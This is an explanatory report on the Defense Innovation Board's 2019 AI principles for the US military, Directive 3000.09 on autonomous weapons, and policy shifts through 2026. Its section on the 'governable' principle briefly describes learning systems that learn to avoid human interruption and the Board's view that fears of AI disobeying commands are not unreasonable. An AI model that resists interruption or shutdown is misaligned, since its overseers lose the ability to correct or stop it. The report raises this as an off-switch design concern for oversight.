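# The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document on AI principles and its twelve recommendations

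## What is the supporting document, and how was it written?

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, proposed five ethical principles for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) and twelve recommendations for putting them into practice. It published the proposal in two documents, both addressed to the Secretary of Defense. The primary document is an 11-page report, *AI Principles*. A 74-page white paper with the same title, marked “Supporting Document”, contains the Board's reasoning.

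The Obama administration created the Board to advise the Department on technology. By 2019 its members included executives from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to Defense Daily (2019), and its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Legally, it was a federal advisory committee, so it could study a question, take evidence and vote on advice, but it could not make policy and did not speak for the Department. FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* quotes Schmidt as saying on the day of the vote, “This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy.”

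According to FedScoop, the Department created the Joint AI Center (JAIC), its central AI office in 2019, at least partly because of an earlier Board recommendation. The 2019 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy, made one senior official responsible for coordinating the Department's AI work and helping to develop ethical and legal policies for it. The Board identified that official as the JAIC's director, at the time Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan. Four of the twelve recommendations assign tasks to the JAIC, which the Department later merged into its Chief Digital and AI Office.

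The Board itself also no longer exists. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Science Board, another advisory panel, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since 2025.) The merged board scheduled a three-day closed meeting for May 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

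### From the request to the vote

The Department asked for the principles in July 2018, shortly after a protest at Google. Some 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Department program that used AI to help identify suspected militants, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, links the request to the protest, saying that the Department needed Silicon Valley's talent, feared more resistance, and wanted to show that it took ethics seriously. The Board's account was milder, saying that the Department wanted a dialogue while its use of AI was still new. But the Board also listed repairing the Department's faltering ties with universities and private companies as one reason for having principles, so Klare's reading is probably at least partly right.

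An internal working group began meeting monthly in August 2018. It drew on about 25 organizations, among them all the armed services and their lawyers, and included officials from partner countries. The Board then held three closed sessions with outside experts, at Harvard in January 2019, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. It planned a public hearing alongside each session. It could not hold the first hearing because it had to announce public meetings in the Federal Register, whose office was closed during a federal government shutdown. It held the other two and published transcripts.

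The guests included Yann LeCun of Facebook; Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI; a legal adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross; an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; and Michael Klare, then at the Arms Control Association. The Board noted that they did not necessarily endorse the result.

Heather Roff, a researcher attached to the Board for the project, drafted the text with members of its Science and Technology subcommittee. The footnotes cite several of her papers. The Board cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials then “cross-examined” the draft, looking for places where it might hinder operations. The Board said their comments helped it refine the recommendations, but did not say which ones changed.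 It also tested the principles in a classified “red team” session, where participants look for weaknesses, and in a tabletop exercise.

The Defense Innovation Board voted on its AI principles at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. The Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list twelve voting members, five of them on the phone, and record that the principles passed "with all in favor." The members made one late change, rewording the fifth principle after some debate because the computer scientist Danny Hillis wanted an explicit human off switch. Members of the public could speak for two minutes each, but only after the vote, and the rules barred the Board from answering them.

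The supporting document describes a 12-month process, while the primary document describes a 15-month study. The Board did not explain the difference. The 15 months run from the request to the vote. The 12 months may cover only the working group's 13 monthly meetings, which would have taken about a year.

### What the two documents contain

Both documents contain the same five principles and, with trivial differences in wording, the same twelve recommendations. The primary document is more political. In it, the Board dwelt on Chinese and Russian investment in AI and compared the field to civil and chemical engineering before those were formal disciplines, when builders learned from accidents.

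The supporting document has five chapters. The first explains what AI is and why the Department should care about AI ethics. The second describes the ethical commitments the Department already has, and the third goes through the principles one by one. The fourth gives the recommendations in three pages, and the fifth is a one-page conclusion. Five appendices cover definitions, the drafting process, the law of war, the Department's buying and testing procedures, and other organizations' AI principles. In the last appendix, the Board wrote that no other military had published anything comparable.

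The principles, in brief:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate levels of judgment over AI systems and answer for what comes of them.
- **Equitable:** the Department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
- **Traceable:** technical experts understand how the Department builds and runs its systems, and can audit the methods and data.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined domain of use, and the Department tests it within that domain throughout its life.
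- **Governable:** systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut them off.

The Board expected some AI principles to override others depending on context, but it did not rank them or give a rule for deciding which should take priority. Six of the twelve recommendations cover rules, oversight and training, and the other six cover testing and research.

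### What the Board meant by AI

The 2019 authorization act required the Secretary of Defense to define AI within a year and offered five working definitions. The Board rejected all five. One covered systems that act in unpredictable circumstances “without significant human oversight,” or that learn from data. The Board thought this definition confused AI with autonomy and left unclear how to classify a system that learns during development and is then frozen before use. The other four relied on human-like thought or behavior, or on acting “rationally.” The Board pointed out that sonar has no human counterpart and that philosophers and economists do not agree on what rationality is. The Department's 2018 AI strategy defined AI by tasks that normally require human intelligence, and the Board similarly objected that bees and ants also recognize patterns.

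The Board instead defined AI as "information processing techniques and technologies used to perform a goal-oriented task," together with the means to reason in pursuing that task. This definition covers both machine learning, in which software learns from data, and the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s.

The definition is deliberately broad. The Board said that it fits what the Department had been building for 40 years and reinforces the point that this earlier work took place under existing ethical rules. But a great deal of ordinary software also performs a goal-oriented task, so it's not obvious where the principles would stop applying.

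At the October meeting, a member of the public asked what makes AI different. The supporting document addresses this question in three lists. The first contains six features that the Board does not consider new: AI is a general-purpose technology, as electricity was; existing law covers it; people remain responsible for it; it automates work; it can give its owner an advantage; and it rests on ordinary engineering. The second contains two old problems that AI might make worse. Fast systems reacting to each other could escalate a conflict that nobody wanted, and states could find it harder to signal their intentions or to work out who attacked them.

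Eight features made the list of what is new, though the Board conceded that some differ in degree more than in kind:

- AI can replace human judgment as well as assist it.
- Researchers don't yet know how to assure the safety of some machine learning systems, especially those that keep learning in use.
- It spreads cheaply across many tasks at once.
- Its rate and direction of progress are hard to predict.
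- Private companies lead the field, outside the traditional defense industry.
- Other states and armed groups can get hold of it easily, which weakens export controls.
- It depends on huge datasets, which may carry bias and which an enemy can tamper with.
- It makes mistakes no person would make, such as taking a turtle for a rifle.

Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, argued that AI does not fundamentally change how the US employs advanced weapons, since many air-to-air missiles already find their own aimpoint after launch. But Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University, the Board member who presented the principles, told the October meeting that AI does differ fundamentally from “just another piece of technology,” as Defense Daily reported. The Board's lists leave room for both views, because Niewood's point is about weapons,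 while most of what the Board counted as new would apply equally to other systems, such as payroll.

### Building on values the Department already has

The Board argued that principles need to be grounded in values, and that the relevant values for a document about the Department of Defense are those of the Department and of American democracy. It did not try to derive its principles from moral philosophy. In practice, it drew on the Constitution, the law of war (the international law that governs conduct in armed conflict), treaties, and the codes of the armed services. According to the Department's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), the new principles would address only questions that this framework may not cover.

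The Board admitted that the existing framework has a gap, because its rules mostly concern weapons and the use of force. For everything else, including intelligence, logistics and personnel, the Department has no formal ethics framework and relies on general values such as integrity and honor. Yet the Board expected most of the Department's AI to be used in these other areas.

The document's main evidence that the Department can handle dangerous technology is the Navy's nuclear-powered ships. The Board wrote that they had sailed for more than five decades and over 162 million miles without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life. It offered the ships as an example of a safety culture and said it was not proposing to put AI in charge of anything nuclear. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) remarked that nobody had yet put the ships to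 the ultimate test of sinking them. A more serious difficulty is that reactor engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail, whereas the Board's own list of what is new about AI includes that the cause of a mistake may not be clear even afterwards. The Navy's record is good evidence that the Department can be careful over a long period, but weaker evidence that the same kind of care will work for AI.

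### Why “equitable” and not “fair”

Most AI ethics codes of the time had a principle of fairness. The Board avoided the word because the Department seeks an unfair advantage in combat, which the Board thought makes war less likely. “In many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair,” McQuade said, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*.

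The Board expected this principle to matter more outside combat, because in combat the Department already intends to harm its adversaries, within the law. It was worried about personnel software. A program that picks people for promotion may repeat any bias in the records of past promotions it learns from. A program that predicts misconduct may lead a superior to mistreat someone who has done nothing wrong. The Board therefore wanted checks on where data comes from, limits on how long the Department keeps personal data, and a way for people to dispute a program's assessment of them.

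The supporting document's main example is an Idaho court case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state used an automated formula to allocate Medicaid benefits to adults with developmental disabilities, and did not show recipients how it worked. An examination found flawed data, statistical errors and uneven results for different groups, and in 2016 a judge ruled that the program violated due process. In a footnote, the Board conceded that the tool may have been a plain mathematical formula and not AI. The lesson about bad historical data holds either way, but the footnote shows that the definition of AI does little to limit which systems the document discusses.

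The Board also held that some bias is good. A designer may weight a system on purpose, and the Department should want systems that are “appropriately biased” toward hitting enemy combatants and sparing civilians. This is why the principle forbids only *unintended* bias. The distinction is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the principle is mainly for non-combat systems, because a system that is worse at telling civilians from fighters in one population than in another has an unintended bias that can get people killed. According to Klare, the Google employees' objections had included bias in identifying targets.

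### What people made of it

In the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019), one writer praised the open process as an example for other countries, while another feared that excessive caution would stifle research. A third, Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman, objected that the Board appeared to have no Black or Hispanic members, although racial minorities made up as much as 40 percent of the armed forces. The Arms Control Association asked for human control over every AI-equipped weapon, “clearly and without exception,” but the Board settled on “appropriate levels of judgment.”

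Klare, writing after the vote, stressed that the expert meetings were held behind closed doors. He concluded that the Board had sought a middle course, opening the way for more military AI while trying to reassure skeptics that it could be humane. The Board more or less agreed, writing that the principles were not meant to gloss over contentious issues or to restrict the Department's capabilities. McQuade said that the Board had listened even to “people who believe there is no ethical use of AI,” according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. But the Board did not adopt their position, since the Department had asked how to use AI ethically, not whether to use it.

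Charles Mathewes was more critical in the blog post *Kantian terminators*. He found no independent ethical assessment or self-criticism in the process, and compared the result to Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil." The Board did call the Department "a deeply ethical organization" in both documents, which is odd praise from an independent adviser. Mathewes also saw no sign that the Board wanted ethical reflection to continue. He was wrong about that, because McQuade told reporters, according to Federal News Network, that the Department should keep discussing the subject with the public as the field changes.

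Supporters mostly liked the detail. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* suggested that the Board or the Department approach the campaigners, since neither side wants weapons that run out of control. The president of Brookings, the retired general John Allen, had taken part in the consultations. Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* (2019) judged that the Board had gone further than the technology companies, whose codes mostly lacked rules on tracing results or on sharing tools within the organization. The article also considered the Department better placed to follow through, because the Department was just starting to adopt AI and already had the JAIC to build the principles in. But it noted that the Department would be applying the guidelines to itself, and that the Department's leaders might one day feel constrained by them.

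## What does it say about autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09?

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that pick their own targets, in 2012, long before it had AI principles. The Directive, revised in 2023, governs how people design, test, approve and use these weapons. The Defense Innovation Board borrowed the Directive's central standard and extended it to all of the Department's AI. None of the Board's twelve recommendations was to change the Directive.

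### Autonomy is not AI

The Board distinguished AI, which is a set of techniques, from autonomy, which is a kind of behavior. A system is autonomous if it can carry out its task without further direction, whatever techniques it uses. Even a sensor wired to a trigger may qualify. A program that only recommends supply orders to a clerk may use a lot of AI but have no autonomy. The Board expected most systems that combine AI and autonomy to do unarmed work such as maintenance, medical aid and disaster relief.

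The supporting document gives two definitions. Under the Directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that can select and engage targets on its own after someone activates it, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study defined autonomy more generally as the ability to devise and choose among courses of action, using knowledge of the world, the situation and the system itself. This definition is broader because it also covers systems that aren't weapons, such as delivery robots, but it is more demanding because it requires a system to have knowledge of itself, which a simple homing missile lacks.

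The Directive's definition depends on the word “select,” and the Board thought the line between selecting a target and merely detecting one was still open for discussion. For example, a missile might circle over an area, pick up a radar signal and dive at the source. One could say that the missile selected the radar, or that the people who launched it had already selected every radar in the area and the missile only detected one.

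Under the current version of the Directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chose the target. If the operator chose a particular formation of tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator chose only a model of tank, the weapon is autonomous, as is the missile in the example. A semi-autonomous weapon may still identify potential targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

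The Board's own examples show how loosely AI and autonomy are connected:

| System | What it is | Does it use AI? | Position under the Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claymore, CAPTOR and Quickstrike | US land and sea mines | Not needed | Excluded, like all mines |
| Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner | US anti-radar drones of the 1980s, never fully deployed | No | Autonomous weapons |
| Harpy and Harop | Israeli anti-radar drones, in service | Not needed | Autonomous weapons |
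| Sea Hunter and Orca | Uncrewed US Navy vessels for hunting submarines | Possibly | Unarmed, so no senior review |

The Directive excludes mines, though some fit its definition of an autonomous weapon. A CAPTOR mine, for example, waits underwater and releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, which fits the definition about as well as anything in the table. The Board noted that the Directive excludes many systems that would otherwise qualify, and that such a minimal definition makes it hard to tell "autonomous" from "automatic." The Department's Law of War Manual, which the Board quoted in an appendix, gives mines as an example of "rudimentary autonomous weapons." The exclusion is therefore a policy choice, presumably made because other rules already govern mines.

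Later writers have also noted how broad the definition is. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that it includes mundane platforms that militaries have had for decades. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* adds that many weapons fit several of the Department's categories depending on their mode. Its example is C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells. The Department's 2023 Directive partly deals with this. It counts a weapon with any autonomous mode as autonomous, but requires no senior review if an operator supervises the weapon and it only defends bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks.

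### “Appropriate levels of human judgment”

The Directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Board's first principle, "responsible," keeps most of this phrase but drops the reference to force, so that it also covers software for personnel, health care and logistics.

To defend the word "appropriate," the Board quoted the US delegation's 2016 statement at international talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The delegation acknowledged that some might find the word too vague, but argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. The right level depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, whether civilians are nearby, how quickly conditions may change, and what the risks and the mission are. It would also change with new technology. This argument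 is reasonable as far as it goes, since a gun that shoots down missiles over open ocean plausibly needs less human attention per shot than a drone that hunts vehicles in a town.

But the delegation did not set a minimum or say how to weigh these factors. The glossary of the 2023 Directive defines “failure,” “fielding” and “operator,” but not “appropriate levels of human judgment.” In practice, the reviewing officials decide what the phrase means. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it is exempt. Human judgment is the first item on the checklist for both reviews.

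Senior review could make a vague standard more specific over time, much as court cases do. But in 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it, and in 2023 it was still unclear whether any had. Critics who find the standard too vague can therefore fairly judge it by its track record, of which there was little or no public evidence in 2023.

### Who is responsible, and what they must know

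The Board divided responsibility by time. Before hostilities, it lies with the people who design, buy and test a system and train others to use it. Their authorities often overlap, and people tend to trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, so the Board wanted vendors, program managers and leaders to coordinate from the start. During hostilities, responsibility lies with commanders and operators, who need a clear chain of command and reliable communications. Afterwards, the Department can hold its people accountable under military law, and the United States is responsible under international law for wrongful acts by its forces.

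The Board also noted that the government indemnifies some contractors against harm that their products cause to third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks. It suggested that the Department consider this when buying AI, but did not propose a change.

The Board compared responsibility to consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who orders the use of an AI system normally does so voluntarily and intentionally, so the third condition is the most likely to fail. To be informed, the commander needs training, intelligence, awareness of the situation and adequate information about how the system behaves.

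Yet the Board also warned that it may become harder to tell when systems are failing or working outside their domain of use as they include more machine-learned parts. If nobody could have told the commander how a system was likely to behave, the commander doesn't meet the Board's conditions for being responsible. Presumably the responsibility then falls on the people who built and approved the system, but the Board did not say so.

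### Circuit breakers

Judgment also takes time. The Board wanted decision makers to have "off-ramps" from a growing conflict. These off-ramps are usually political or diplomatic and slow to work out, and AI systems that react to an enemy's systems might not leave enough time for them.

The Board modeled its solution on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset threshold. The Department might similarly limit the kind or amount of force a system may use, disconnect some cyber systems from each other, or require separate authorization for different operations. In a footnote, the Board mentioned a proposal by two scholars with Air Force ties for an AI-based nuclear command system similar to Russia's “dead hand.” Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, had both said they personally opposed deploying such systems.

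The analogy with the stock market is imperfect, because a trading halt stops everyone at once, while a military circuit breaker may stop only one side. A commander who fears that the enemy will keep going has a reason to set the threshold high. The Directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, even though the Board thought that rapid escalation was more of a danger with digital systems than with physical ones.

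### Duties bind people, not weapons

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine cannot make the judgments the law of war requires, such as whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. The Board replies in its law-of-war appendix, largely by quoting the Department's manual, that the law has never required a weapon to make such judgments, because an object cannot have obligations. For example, a mine does not have to determine whether its target is lawful, but the person who uses it must follow the law.

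The same goes for someone who uses a weapon that selects its own targets. They must not use it where they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions. These precautions may be more demanding when the weapon is more sophisticated. The manual's examples are monitoring the weapon and building it to deactivate after a certain time.

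This argument is legally strong, and it rules out blaming the machine. But people can weigh the expected harm of an attack only if they can roughly predict what the weapon will do, so the argument depends on how well the Department can test the weapon.

The appendix also contains a more ambitious claim, from a 2018 US working paper, that using a new technology is likely to be more ethical than refraining if it advances the values behind the law of war, such as protecting civilians. The paper suggested asking, among other things, whether the technology reduces unnecessary suffering and whether it helps to distinguish civilians from combatants. These questions are sensible, but a weapon that meets both criteria in testing could still fail to meet them in war.

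### The missing answer on a ban

During the public consultation, some people called for a preemptive international ban on autonomous weapons. The Board acknowledged this in a footnote and referred readers to the law-of-war appendix for further discussion, but the appendix does not discuss a ban.

The supporting document argues that existing law covers new technology. This rebuts the claim that autonomous weapons fall into a legal vacuum, but it doesn't show that new law is unnecessary. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, for example, even though the general rules of war already applied to lasers.

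Supporters of a ban also make a moral argument, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. The Board listed human dignity among the principles that still apply to AI, but did not consider whether such a killing would violate it. This is a real omission, especially since the Board had invited an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to its expert sessions. It could have argued that a ban would be unenforceable, or that it would lead to more civilian deaths by ruling out more precise weapons.

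### “Governable” and the off switch

The fifth principle, "governable," deals with system failures. The Board assumed that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It wanted designers to work out how each system might fail, isolate systems so that failures don't spread, and make it possible to interrupt them safely. A high-risk system should also be able to detect when it has left its domain of use, and then request human guidance or stop.

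A system that is still learning can be hard to interrupt. If it learns from rewards and interruptions reduce those rewards, it may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. The Board cited a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that some such systems can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions.

Before its vote, the Board disagreed most about whether every system needs an off switch. The final text calls for “human or automated disengagement or deactivation” of systems that show “unintended escalatory or other behavior.” Board member Danny Hillis had pushed for a human switch and got the word “human” included, but because the text says “human or automated,” a system that can only shut itself down would also comply.

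The Board explained in a footnote why it did not require that people be able to disable every AI system completely. The Department may already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI could constrain the Department. The Board added that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands were “not unreasonable.”

The comparison with existing weapons is weaker than it looks. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but a shell is in the air for a short time and goes roughly where the crew aimed it. A drone may search for hours and then choose a target its operator has never seen, so being unable to recall it is a much bigger problem.

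The Department changed this clause when it adopted the principles in February 2020, although GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the official list “just about identical” to the Board's. The adopted version, which the 2023 Directive reprints, requires “the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior.” It omits the words “human or automated,” so it no longer specifies who or what deactivates the system. It also omits the reference to escalation, although “unintended behavior” is broad enough to include it. On the other hand, the Department replaced the Board's “should” with “will.”

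The Department also changed the “Responsible” principle. The Board wanted “human beings” to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI. The Department assigned responsibility to “DoD personnel,” added that they must exercise care, and left out “outcomes,” the word that would have mattered most to anyone harmed by a system.

### The 2023 revision

The Department reissued the Directive in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, describes this as the first major update since 2012. The Department made the update partly because people misunderstood the policy. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots in the Pentagon's basement, while many people in the building believed the Directive prohibited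 autonomous weapons. Lawfare explained that the Directive bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra review.

According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the core of the policy stayed the same. But the 2012 version did not explicitly address AI, and the 2023 version does so at length. Any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be consistent with the five principles, which began as outside advice. For weapons that need senior review, this is now a condition of approval. Officials must verify before development that there are plans to ensure consistency, and before fielding that the use of AI will be consistent. Testers must also confirm that they can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data.

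The revision also follows the Board in treating AI as a component of only some autonomous weapons, but it does not define AI. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had criticized the Department for applying its principles to “AI-enabled autonomous systems” without defining the term anywhere.

The Directive comes close to Hillis's position on the off switch but does not adopt it. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or seek further operator input. But only “operator-supervised” weapons must, by definition, let a person stop an engagement. Some of these can skip senior review if they are purely defensive, so the policy gives designers an incentive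 to include an off switch more than it requires one.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Board stressed in 2019 that such a waiver did not cover legal review, and the 2023 version of the directive still requires legal review separately, outside the waiver clause.

### The dispute in 2026

The 2023 version may soon be replaced. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to update the Directive and required annual reviews. The White House wanted the policy to keep pace with AI and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Department met it.

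The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their technology. Many observers saw this as a response to the Department's legal battle with Anthropic, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company that wants to keep its models out of autonomous weapons has to define such weapons, so the definition matters for contracts as well as weapons reviews.

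In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Department should update its definitions, because no one could agree on what “autonomous weapons” means. A Senate panel had also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Department is organizing to use more of these weapons. On September 30, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the 2023 Directive, combatant commanders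 may use autonomous weapons only in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval. That rule will also bind the new command unless a rewrite changes it.

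## What did it recommend on rules, oversight and training, and what was done?

Less than three weeks after the Board's vote, *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the principles a milestone but warned that “the real challenge of adoption and implementation is just beginning.” CNAS thought the principles would need strong leadership from the JAIC, support from senior officers and outside groups, and more technical experts inside the Department. Adoption took less than four months, but the Department was still working on implementation when new leaders changed course in 2026.

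### Making the principles official (recommendation 1)

Because the Board could only advise, it asked the JAIC to tell the Secretary of Defense which announcements and policy documents would “ensure the lasting nature” of the principles. It also hoped they would lead to more detailed guidelines and directives.

Secretary Mark Esper directed his chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to adopt the principles formally, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The department adopted them on February 21, 2020, and Deasy announced the adoption three days later. The official announcement, Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, made the JAIC the focal point for implementation and confirmed that the principles cover combat and non-combat uses.

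The Department kept the Board's five headings but rewrote the text under them. Apart from “governable,” the main changes were:

| Principle | The Board, 2019 | The Department, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | “Human beings” are responsible, including for outcomes | “DoD personnel” are responsible and must exercise care; no mention of outcomes |
| Equitable | “Avoid” unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | “Minimize” unintended bias |
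| Traceable | The engineering discipline is advanced enough for “technical experts” to understand AI systems | The Department develops and deploys AI so that “relevant personnel” understand it |
| Reliable | A well-defined “domain of use”; testing for safety, security and “robustness” | Well-defined “uses”; testing for safety, security and “effectiveness” |

Some of these changes weakened the principles. "DoD personnel" leaves out the contractors who build many of the systems, although contracts can bind them separately. Dropping "robustness" also weakened the principles, because a program may be effective at finding vehicles in clear desert images but fail in fog or against camouflage.

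The adopted "traceable" principle is arguably better than the Board's because it applies to each system. The Board's version is about the state of an engineering discipline, so it's hard to say whether a single system complies with it. The adopted version's "relevant personnel" can also include commanders, who need to understand a system before they can answer for using it.

In the “equitable” principle, the Department replaced “avoid” with “minimize,” a weaker requirement but a more realistic one, since the Board conceded in a footnote that every AI system has some bias. But the Department also broadened the principle by dropping the reference to harm, so it covers unintended bias even where nobody gets hurt.

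After a change of administration, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles almost word for word in a May memorandum from Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, and applied them to AI “of any scale,” for business as well as war. Hicks set six areas of work: governance, the trust of the people who use AI in combat, buying and maintaining systems, setting requirements, outside partnerships, and the workforce. She gave a new working council 150 days to finish a plan, which made it due in October 2021. The Department published the plan, its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022. It divided the six areas into specific tasks and named an office to lead each task.

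The Department carried out the first recommendation fairly quickly, and the result lasted for several years. But apart from the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons, the Department relied mostly on memoranda and strategies. A new Secretary can supersede those with another memorandum.

### Do the principles still apply?

In early 2025 it still looked as if they would. President Trump had ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, and the White House budget office had issued new guidance. Air University's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security* reports that defense officials on a panel that spring said the guidance kept essential safeguards and fitted the Department's existing approach, including its ethical standards.

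The department broke with its earlier policy in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) told its staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than “imperfect alignment.” A section on “responsible AI,” which does not mention the five principles, rejects “utopian idealism,” bars models with ideological “tuning,” and requires that within 180 days AI contracts permit “any lawful use.”

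Hegseth went further in a speech at SpaceX a few days later. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He redefined responsible AI, effective immediately, as objectively truthful AI that the Department employs securely and within the law. The Department would judge models "on this standard alone."

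Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called the principles “conspicuously absent” from the strategy. It also raised the concern that commanders might now interpret “meaningful human control” in different ways or ignore it. But that phrase comes from the international debate. The Department's own standard is “appropriate levels of human judgment,” which the strategy does not explicitly rescind either.

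There is a reasonable case for Hegseth's approach. The law of war already imposes many requirements, extra rules can delay tools that would save soldiers' lives, and an elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how its military uses AI. But this last argument applies only to restrictions that companies impose, and the five principles were the Department's own. The Board had also proposed them to address questions that existing law leaves open, and those questions are open again if lawfulness is nearly the whole standard.

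The White House memorandum of June 2026 doesn't name the five principles either, but parts of it resemble them. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. It restores robustness, which the Department dropped in 2020, and defines it as holding up under varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to "governable."

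The memorandum keeps less of “traceable” and “equitable.” It contains no general requirement for auditable methods and data. It forbids the government to “embed ideological bias,” but the Defense Innovation Board was worried about a different problem. The Board cited a recruiting model that Amazon abandoned because it favored men. The model had apparently learned to do this from past applications, most of which came from men. Nobody had put an ideology into the model, so a ban on ideological bias might not cover it.

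The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum “pays lip service” to constitutional rights and privacy.

Neither document from 2026 cancels the principles, so they probably still apply formally. For weapons that need senior review, they remain a condition of approval unless the Department has rewritten the Directive. In practice they now have much less weight. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the JAIC's successor, to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy, and he publicly rejected one of the five principles by name. He also created a “Barrier Removal Board” that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles are not themselves statutory, so the board could presumably waive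 them for a project.

### A committee with authority (recommendation 2)

The Board wanted the Deputy Secretary to set up a senior committee to oversee the Department's AI strategy and make sure that AI projects follow the principles. It thought a committee at this level was necessary because the principles affect many decisions that no AI office controls, such as doctrine, data sharing, cloud computing and hiring.

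The working council that Hicks created in 2021 was much more junior. The Department of Defense asked for colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank from the military departments, the Joint Staff, the General Counsel, the Inspector General and a dozen other offices. Officials of that rank are unlikely to overrule an under secretary who wants a system quickly. The JAIC's director coordinated their work. They could write plans and recommend changes to purchasing rules, but the memorandum gave them no power to stop a project that broke the principles.

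Congress later required a body more like the one the Board proposed. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, with the Deputy Secretary as one of its two chairs. The committee has the seniority the Board wanted, but its main subject is AI more advanced than anything in use today, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). It could help the Department prepare for such systems, but that is a different job from checking current projects against the five principles.

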